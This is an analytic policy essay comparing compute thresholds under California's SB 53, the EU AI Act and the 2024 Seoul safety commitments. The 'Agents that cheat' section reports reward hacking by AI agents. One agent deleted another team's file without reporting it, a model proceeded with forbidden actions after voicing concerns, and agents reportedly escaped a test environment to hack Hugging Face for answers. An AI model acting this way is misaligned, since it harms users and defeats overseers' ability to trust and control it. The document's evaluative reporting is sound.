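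There is little public evidence on compliance with SB 53 so far. The Office of Emergency Services is due to produce its first summary of incidents on 1 January 2027, and the figures will be anonymized and aggregated. The underlying reports are exempt from California's public records law.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law and argued that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods. The dispute was over the meaning of OpenAI's own wording, as one would expect under a law that enforces companies' own promises.

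Supporters see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that it lets companies design their own risk management and government bodies verify their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie report's contributors also show how small the pool of expertise is. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, and another works at Anthropic, which has to file them.

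### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

Engineers estimate the compute for a model's main training run with a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula includes only those "active" ones.

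Take a model with 300 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The original training run used about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 but below California's 10^26. Reinforcement learning and other later training would have to add 6.4 × 10^25 operations, almost 1.8 times the original run, for the model to count as a frontier model under SB 53.

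Suppose another developer wants to match this model a year later. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that improvements in training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability about sixfold each year. The second developer would need only 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. At the same rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^25 after about 15 months.

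The sixfold figure is an average and quite uncertain, and a newcomer may not know the best methods. But a slower rate would only delay the problem. If the gain were threefold a year, the model in the example would need 1.2 × 10^25 operations after one year, still just above the EU threshold, and 4 × 10^24 after two, which is below it.

### Too many models and too few

Until recently, much of the worry about fixed thresholds was that they would catch too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. They expected each year to add more models than the one before. Epoch AI similarly projected about ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, and concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or keep raising the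 threshold.

Both forecasts extrapolate the growth of training compute. If they are right, a law meant for a few leading models will eventually cover many unremarkable ones. SB 53's revenue test reduces this problem, because a small company with a large model would have only the lighter duties.

However, developers can also improve a model in ways that a count of training operations partly or wholly misses:

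- They can let a model reason for longer before it answers. This uses compute each time someone runs the model, and SB 53 counts only training.
- They can connect the model to search engines, code and other tools.
- They can train it on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation, without obviously having to count the compute that went into the stronger one.
- They can use better data or training methods and get more from each operation.

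Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with the leading labs' shift to reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these developments caused the acceleration, but it fits the view that the size of the training run now explains less of a model's capability than it used to.

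A fixed threshold can therefore cover an inefficient model that nobody considers dangerous while missing an efficient one that leads the field.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic published the best evidence yet of the second kind of failure on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high.

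The figure apparently includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes training after the initial run. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement is consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. That is a guess, but it fits Kaplan's wording, since he wrote "most" and not "all".

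Some of SB 53's duties depend on the developer and others on the model. A company that has trained one model using more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer, because the definition has no expiry date. Assuming that at least one Claude model exceeded that threshold, Anthropic is a large frontier developer and must publish a framework and give staff an anonymous channel to raise concerns.

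But suppose the company then releases a new model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and outperforms everything else on the market. SB 53 does not require a transparency report on that model. The company's framework does not have to cover it, and the company is "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents that involve it. An employee who warned the attorney general about the new model would still be protected, however, because the whistleblower part of the act defines catastrophic risk in terms of all foundation models.

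Whatever its revenue, a rival that had never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations could release an identical model and have no duties under SB 53, not even to protect whistleblowers.

Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, so the public may not notice whether a model is above or below SB 53's threshold. But the threshold affects what California could do if the company stopped, because reports on models below it are largely voluntary, as they were before the law.

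The disclosure also showed that compute use is hard to verify from outside. Outsiders had greatly overestimated how much compute these models used, and only Anthropic could correct them. A regulator that relied on public estimates would have misjudged which models its law covered.

### What a threshold is good for

Heim and Koessler (2024) gave the standard defence of the method in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Like Anderljung and Korinek, they valued compute because a developer can calculate it in advance. They recommended that regulators use it as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, follow it with other measures, and update the threshold regularly.

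Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments had chosen their figures with little justification. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones, so she expected fixed thresholds to miss many of the risks they were meant to catch. She preferred thresholds that change as the field does, together with an index that includes other signs of risk.

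Anthropic's disclosure supports Hooker's prediction about fixed thresholds. It is weaker evidence that compute is useless, since Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. When two developers use similar methods, the one with more compute should usually get the better model. But methods differ between companies and improve every year, and companies keep both their methods and compute figures secret.

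The case for using compute as a first filter counts against California's version. A first filter should rarely miss a dangerous model, but false alarms are acceptable if a later stage can clear them with little effort. The 10^26 threshold now misses some of the leading models, and SB 53 has no later stage. Its duties apply to any model above the threshold, however harmless it proves to be, and no capability test can extend them to a model below it.

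The simplest fix would be to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the main objection. Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said such a threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. Four days before Kaplan's statement, he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times that threshold.

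How much Sacks's objection matters depends on whether a company must meet criteria besides compute to qualify. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed tests based on 10^25 operations, $500 million in AI revenue and $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Sina's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026). Requiring a company to pass both the compute test and one of the financial tests would affect few small developers, but Sacks would have a point if compute alone were enough.

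### Other ways to draw the line

Testing what a model can do comes closest to measuring how dangerous it is. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the number of operations used to train it matters little. But if a law relied on such tests, a developer would not know before training whether the law applied, which is also a problem with Anderljung and Korinek's danger-based definition.

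A general capability score would be simpler than a battery of dangerous-capability tests. Ho and colleagues' method of merging benchmarks requires no assumptions about compute, which is attractive because compute has become such an unreliable measure. But the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set its threshold at 155, the company and the regulator could disagree in good faith about whether the model was covered.

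Developers have lately discussed pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, so it would have captured efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, where models gain much of their usefulness for science and coding.

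A relative threshold would move with the industry. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep the number of covered models stable, but a developer would have to know how much compute its rivals had used. It would also do little to address gains in efficiency. If Sacks is right that the largest runs are near 10^27 operations, the relative threshold today would be 10^26, the same as California's.

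Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity-based regulation avoids measuring models. It would use a company's research spending to decide whether the law applies, and the law would cover how the whole company manages risk. This suits many of the duties in SB 53. A company protects its model weights, handles staff complaints and controls internal use of its models as an organisation, so it makes little sense for those duties to vary with the size of one training run. A company can also predict its research budget more easily than its next model's capabilities.

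The main weakness of an entity-based law is that a small company might build a dangerous model cheaply, and efficiency gains make that more likely every year. Accountants would also have to decide what counts as AI research, and a large firm might try to move the work to a partner outside its corporate group. For duties such as risk reports, the law would still need a rule for which of a company's models are covered, since nobody would want a report on every spam filter that Google trains.

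Even so, the entity-based approach handles the Anthropic case much better than SB 53 does, because it would cover the company's new models whether they took 8 × 10^25 operations or 2 × 10^26. SB 53's revenue test is already a partial step toward this approach, and legislators could go further by requiring large developers to report on their most capable models regardless of compute. A low compute threshold could still cover companies that spend too little to qualify.

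SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can verify it. Only the legislature can then change the definitions.

The governor's office announced larger plans on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that a study commissioned by Newsom recommends giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more powerful successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said that from January he would work with the legislature on the recommendations. If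 the state gained these powers, a mistake about scope would have far more serious consequences than it does under SB 53, where the worst outcome for a company is a missing report and a $1 million fine.

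## The EU AI Act and the risks from less capable systems

Under SB 53, a company's duties depend mainly on how much compute it uses to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly bases duties on what people use a system for, but it also has a separate tier for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act is the main alternative to a frontier-only law and is useful for checking what such a law would miss.

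### Rules that follow the use

The Act bans some uses of AI. *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an online guide, lists ten and gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover. High-risk systems are legal but must meet detailed requirements. Chatbots and image generators are mostly subject to transparency requirements, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The Act places almost no requirements on the large majority of AI systems.

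*High-risk AI systems*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains the two ways a system can become high-risk. AI is usually high-risk if it is built into a medical device or machine that EU law already requires an outside body to check before sale. A system can also be high-risk because of its purpose. *Annex III* of the Act lists purposes in eight areas, including filtering job applications, scoring a person's credit, grading students and assessing asylum claims.

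Providers of high-risk systems have duties on data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness, according to a Commission proposal published by the Council of the EU. These duties don't depend on compute. If a bank uses a small statistical model to decide who gets a mortgage, the model's provider has the same duties as the provider of a system built on GPT-6.2 Astra for the same job. The Act defines AI as software that infers from its input how to produce an output, so a checklist that officials wrote by hand probably falls outside it.

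The Act can treat very similar uses differently. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classes a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a caseworker's legal questions about whether a particular person qualifies for benefits. A chatbot that only looks up facts such as the applicant's age is exempt if the caseworker reviews the information. Both could run on the same model. The distinction is sensible, since the first chatbot can affect the decision much more than the second. But a small software company may need a lawyer to find out whether its product is high-risk.

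The Act applies to anyone who places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). However, Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The tier for systemic risk

Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. It must also keep technical documentation, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. The tier for systemic risk adds to these duties. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, puts a general-purpose model in the tier if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. *Article 52* sets out the procedure:

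1. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it.
2. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the tier.
3. The Commission can also designate a model itself, with or without an alert from its scientific panel.
4. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

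A provider that contests the presumption has to base its case on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission considers criteria that include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. The full annex also covers how many businesses and individuals use the model, so the Commission could designate a model partly because it is widely used.

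This is a better design than California's. The hypothetical market-leading model that took 8 × 10^25 operations would be exempt from SB 53's transparency report, but it would be well above the EU threshold. If a later model matched it with only 8 × 10^24 operations, the Commission could still designate the later model. Sexton points out that the California and New York laws include no comparable power. The drawback of the lower threshold is that it covers more models, at least 30 by June 2025 according to the Epoch AI figures he cites. Designation also works only if the Commission notices an efficient model, and Anthropic's disclosure showed how badly outsiders can misjudge compute.

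The extra duties in Article 55 require providers to test their models, including with adversarial attacks, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the models and the hardware they run on from attack.

These duties are broad, so the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that follow its safety chapter write a safety framework and cover four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

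### What applies now

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates as they now stand:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in place |
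| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments delaying them took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. As of December 2026, the EU can therefore enforce its rules on frontier models, but most of its rules on particular uses of AI do not yet apply. Apart from the bans and the transparency rules, European law will for another year be much closer to a frontier-only approach than the text of the Act suggests.

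### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to select childcare benefit claims for officials to check, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. They ordered many families to repay years of benefits, sometimes over small errors in paperwork, and some lost their homes as a result. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

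A frontier-only law would not have covered this model, which was narrow and tiny compared with a language model. The harm would not have met SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk either, because it built up family by family over years.

The same model would be high-risk under the EU AI Act, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The Commission's examples include software that only flags claims for a fraud check, even if a human takes over from there, because being flagged can mean delay or suspension. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, adds that a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, so the tax authority could not have avoided the classification by calling its model a minor procedural aid. The legislators had benefit claimants in mind, describing them in *Recital 58*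 as typically dependent on the payments and vulnerable in relation to the authorities.

It is less clear whether the Act would have prevented the scandal. Documentation and data checks might well have exposed the nationality indicator. But for most uses in Annex III, providers assess their own compliance, and here the provider could have been the tax authority. The rule that a parent could have to repay a whole year's benefit because of one missing receipt was also separate from the model. A fairer model would have flagged fewer innocent families, but those it did flag would still have been treated harshly.

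The Act is also lenient toward older systems. AKOS explains that the high-risk duties apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply eventually.

### A biological model under the Act

Some specialised models predict or design biological molecules and can do little else. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on protein sequences, using 2 × 10^24 operations, and offers it to researchers who want to design enzymes.

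The systemic-risk tier covers only general-purpose models, so the laboratory's lawyers would first ask whether the protein model is one. The Act requires "significant generality" and the ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. In practice, the Commission looks at compute and the type of output. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance consultancy, puts the usual threshold at 10^23 operations for a model that can generate language. The protein model used twenty times that amount but cannot generate language, so it is probably not general-purpose. It might be under Bengio and colleagues' looser definition, which includes AlphaFold 3.

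If the model is not general-purpose, the 10^25 presumption would not apply to it however much compute it used, and the Commission could not designate it. If a court ruled that it was general-purpose, its compute would still be below 10^25, so its provider would have only the basic duties unless the Commission designated the model.

The Act's high-risk rules do not cover the biological design model either. Biological design is not among the uses listed in Annex III. The Commission can add uses without new legislation, but only within the annex's eight existing areas, none of which fits this use. A research tool is also not a regulated product such as a medical device or a toy. None of the Act's bans applies, and if the laboratory developed the model solely for scientific research, none of the Act applies to it.

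The Act does better when a frontier model uses the biological model as a tool. Article 55 requires the frontier model's provider to consider risks from the use of its model, which should include what it can do with specialised software. This helps with novices who rely on a chatbot for guidance, but not with experts who download the biological model and use it directly.

This example therefore counts against the frontier-only approach but does not support the EU's alternative. The Act's list of uses covers the harms its drafters had in mind, which involved employers, banks, police forces and welfare offices. Anderljung and Korinek had proposed targeted laws for dangerous narrow tools, and the EU would need such a law as much as California would.

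### Agents that cheat

The newest evidence about weaker models comes from a test of "reward hacking", in which an AI agent finds a shortcut that makes a task look finished. The test is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the security start-up Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026 for its safety tests. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

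*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios spread over 11 simulated environments. Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

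Among the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. It also lists open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst.

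On this test, the two models that lead the general capability rankings are among those that cheat least, so a law that covered only those two would miss the agents that cheat most. This result counts against the assumption that all risk rises with capability.

But the cheating rate does not measure how much damage a model does. A rough formula separates the two:

expected harm = number of tasks × cheating rate × average harm per cheat

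At the test rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat 8 times in 1,000 tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash 628 times. If each cheat cost the user a hypothetical €10 with Flash and €1,000 with Astra, the total would be €6,280 for Flash and €8,000 for Astra. At these rates, Astra does more harm overall if its average cheat is more than about 78 times as costly as Flash's. This could happen if companies give the more capable agent harder jobs and wider access. Gray Swan's score counts a deleted file and a trivial shortcut equally.

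Reports from ordinary use also suggest that most misbehaviour does little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. A language model rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning critical or irreversible harm. Nobody verified the reports, and people post about dramatic failures more readily than dull ones, so the true share of severe incidents may be lower.

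Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that leading models also cheat in cybersecurity tests. AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules forbid. It treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. Its definition and tasks differ from Gray Swan's, so the two sets of rates are not comparable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and carried them out anyway. AISI warned that harm could grow with capability even at a constant cheating rate, because a more capable model can find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage. A weak model that cheats in most of its runs could not have done what a group of OpenAI agents did in July 2026, when, according to InternetUA, they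 broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in search of the answers to a test.

Frequent small cheats may still be a warning. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes that view, and some research supports it. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misbehaviour. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, a high rate of cheating in a cheap model is a reason to test its developer's next, stronger one.

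The EU AI Act would do little about the deleted file. Tidying a software store is not a high-risk use. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines treat a smaller variant of a general-purpose model as general-purpose too, so the basic duties, which concern paperwork and copyright, very likely apply to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google would have to test for systemic risks only if the model is in the higher tier, which depends mainly on its training compute.

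### Existing law and scarce regulators

A supporter of frontier-only rules can accept most of this and still oppose a broader AI law, on the grounds that existing law already covers some of these harms. In December 2021, for example, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for processing applicants' nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way, under rules that are not specific to AI. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, contract and negligence law may provide a remedy, and customers can read Gray Swan's results and buy a different product.

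The Dutch fine is also the best evidence against relying on general law. It came after the government had fallen, and one public body paid it to the state. High-risk duties are meant to make somebody examine a model before it reaches thousands of families, while most general law applies only after the model is in use. Claimants who suspect that a model is biased would struggle to prove it, especially if no one has kept documentation.

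The choice between regulating AI tools and prosecuting the people who misuse them is less clear-cut for sexual deepfakes. Sexton praises the US Take It Down Act for targeting people who distribute the images. The EU now restricts the tools as well. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, nobody may sell or use an AI system that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban applies to models of any size, and it can be enforced against a company that sells a "nudify" app before any customer shares a picture. It will be less effective against free software that people run at home, where prosecuting distributors may work better.

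The argument about scarce regulators is stronger for frontier models than for most software, because few people can assess these models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for outside auditors with access to companies' confidential information, and concentrate on general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They define four levels of assurance and say the two highest are not yet feasible. Even the lower levels require more auditors than now exist. If the same few experts also had to inspect every hiring tool in Europe, they would have little time for the models that could help with a cyberattack.

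In the EU, the people who supervise less capable systems would mostly not be the ones who supervise frontier models. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, and the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. An official who knows employment law can check a hiring tool without being able to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The 2026 amendments blur this division, however. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, which adds to its specialists' workload.

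### Compliance costs and the pressure to simplify

There is little hard evidence on what the high-risk rules cost, because the duties have not begun and the postponement delays any measurement. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the price. That forecast was for an average system under a draft that later changed. The burden would be heavier for a start-up with one product than for a company that can spread its legal costs over fifty.

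The case for the postponement was partly practical. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards companies need to prove compliance were not ready. Supporters of a narrow scope have a fair point here, since the rules for a few dozen models started on schedule while those for thousands of different products were delayed.

The Commission also wanted the wider package to cut administrative costs for businesses, according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*. The final law extends simplified compliance from small firms to somewhat larger ones. It also narrows the product route into the high-risk category. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Neither change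 seems unreasonable in itself.

The digital rights network EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendments weaken the Act, reward industry lobbying and will encourage further attempts to reopen EU digital law. It also complains that companies can still export systems that the EU bans at home. EDRi is an advocacy group, and its prediction is still hard to test. But a government that chooses broad rules has to defend them against many more industries than a frontier-only law would affect, and the EU made concessions before the Act's main duties had applied to anyone.

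## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 and whether companies kept them

In May 2024, at the second AI safety summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted, the leading companies made written promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments had no legal force, but they covered much of what binding rules in California and the European Union later required of frontier developers. There is now a fair amount of evidence on how companies treated the commitments.

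### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text, contains eight commitments. The most important are these:

- Each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France.
- It would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose them.
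- It would decide in advance what to do if a model reached a threshold.
- In the extreme, it would agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

Suppose a company decides that none of its models may guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Its tests show that a new model can do this. The company trains the model to refuse and adds a filter, but testers get past both. The company has to keep the model off the market until it finds a safeguard that works. If even keeping the model in-house is too risky, the company has to stop developing it.

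The companies kept much discretion for themselves. Each one chooses its own thresholds, consults its home government only "as appropriate", and may withhold commercially sensitive details. The signatories also wrote that their approaches "may evolve in the future", though they promised to publish their reasons for any change. Near the end, they set a stricter standard than in most of the text: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

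The commitments cover only frontier models, which the signatories defined in nearly the same words the UK government had used for the Bletchley summit. The commitments do not mention military customers. Read literally, they make no exception for them, so a signatory with a model too dangerous to deploy could not deliver it to an army either.

### Who signed and who published

Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. Magic and Nvidia from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China signed later.

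The promise to publish a safety framework was the easiest to check, and it was due by the Paris summit of February 2025. Nine months after the summit, eight of the 20 signatories had published no framework, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) name six of them: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The two counts would agree if the other two are IBM and Samsung, which Stelling and colleagues do not list as having published a framework or as having failed to.

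Most of the missing companies were some way behind the leaders in capability. Such a company could argue that it had nothing to test because none of its models matched the most advanced ones. That might excuse it from testing, but it had still promised to publish a framework by a fixed date.

The leading developers all published safety frameworks, though xAI's was only a draft in February 2025. It published the final version in August, half a year late.

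### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues did most of their work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A definite commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

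The scores rate what companies wrote, not what they did, and the benchmark is deliberately more demanding than the Seoul text. The figures therefore do not mean that the typical company kept 18% of its promises. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The peer comparison is more useful because it shows that companies could have promised far more without inventing anything new.

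Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders can verify. Companies mostly used words such as "severe" without saying what would count, which falls well short of the Seoul commitment to make it possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. Most frameworks were also noncommittal about when the company would pause. The median score on safeguards against loss of control, which was half of the Bletchley agenda, was 6%.

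Several companies measure their own risk against their competitors'. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible. Anthropic's May 2025 framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards had already created most of the risk. This has some logic, since holding back a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But if every company reasons this way, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them.

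### Frameworks that became weaker

Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. xAI's draft had specific capability thresholds and a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and the final version had neither. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose scores on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. Google DeepMind had set a fairly precise threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. It replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and stopped naming the internal councils responsible for decisions.

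The signatories had promised to give their reasons for such changes, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these. A company may still have good reasons to rewrite a threshold that turned out to be badly designed.

Anthropic, by contrast, removed its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026 and published a long explanation. It therefore kept its promise to be open about changes, but dropping the pause is hard to reconcile with its promise to stop if risks stay above the thresholds, which has no exception for competition. The company could argue that the clause on evolving approaches covers all eight commitments, including that one, but then any company could drop the central promise made in Seoul whenever it wanted.

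### The White House pledges of 2023

Before the Seoul commitments, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary pledges from 15 companies in 2023. Apple added its name in 2024. The pledges included testing models with simulated attacks, protecting model weights and reporting on capabilities and safety.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the White House pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of them independently scored each company on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

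Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | White House pledges, score from Wang and colleagues | Safety framework, score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two columns measure different things, so the lower figures on the right do not show a decline. Companies rank similarly in both, with OpenAI and Anthropic at the top. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% on the White House pledges, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may help companies keep their promises, or the companies that join may already have larger safety teams and more to publish.

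The worst result was on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good security that it sensibly does not describe. Some of the 11 also develop few models, so the pledge was a poor fit for them. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Many companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they don't make any.

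The July 2023 version of the pledges had the same gap as the Frontier Model Forum's definition of "frontier", because it covered only models more powerful than the best then on the market, such as GPT-4. The September version covered models more powerful than each company's own best, so it at least applied to new models from companies behind the leaders.

### An outside check on Anthropic

Scores based on published documents cannot establish whether a model is safe. An outsider has to examine the company's own argument that it is, as METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has done several times with Anthropic.

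Anthropic argued in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend. It reasoned in part that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe, unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm.

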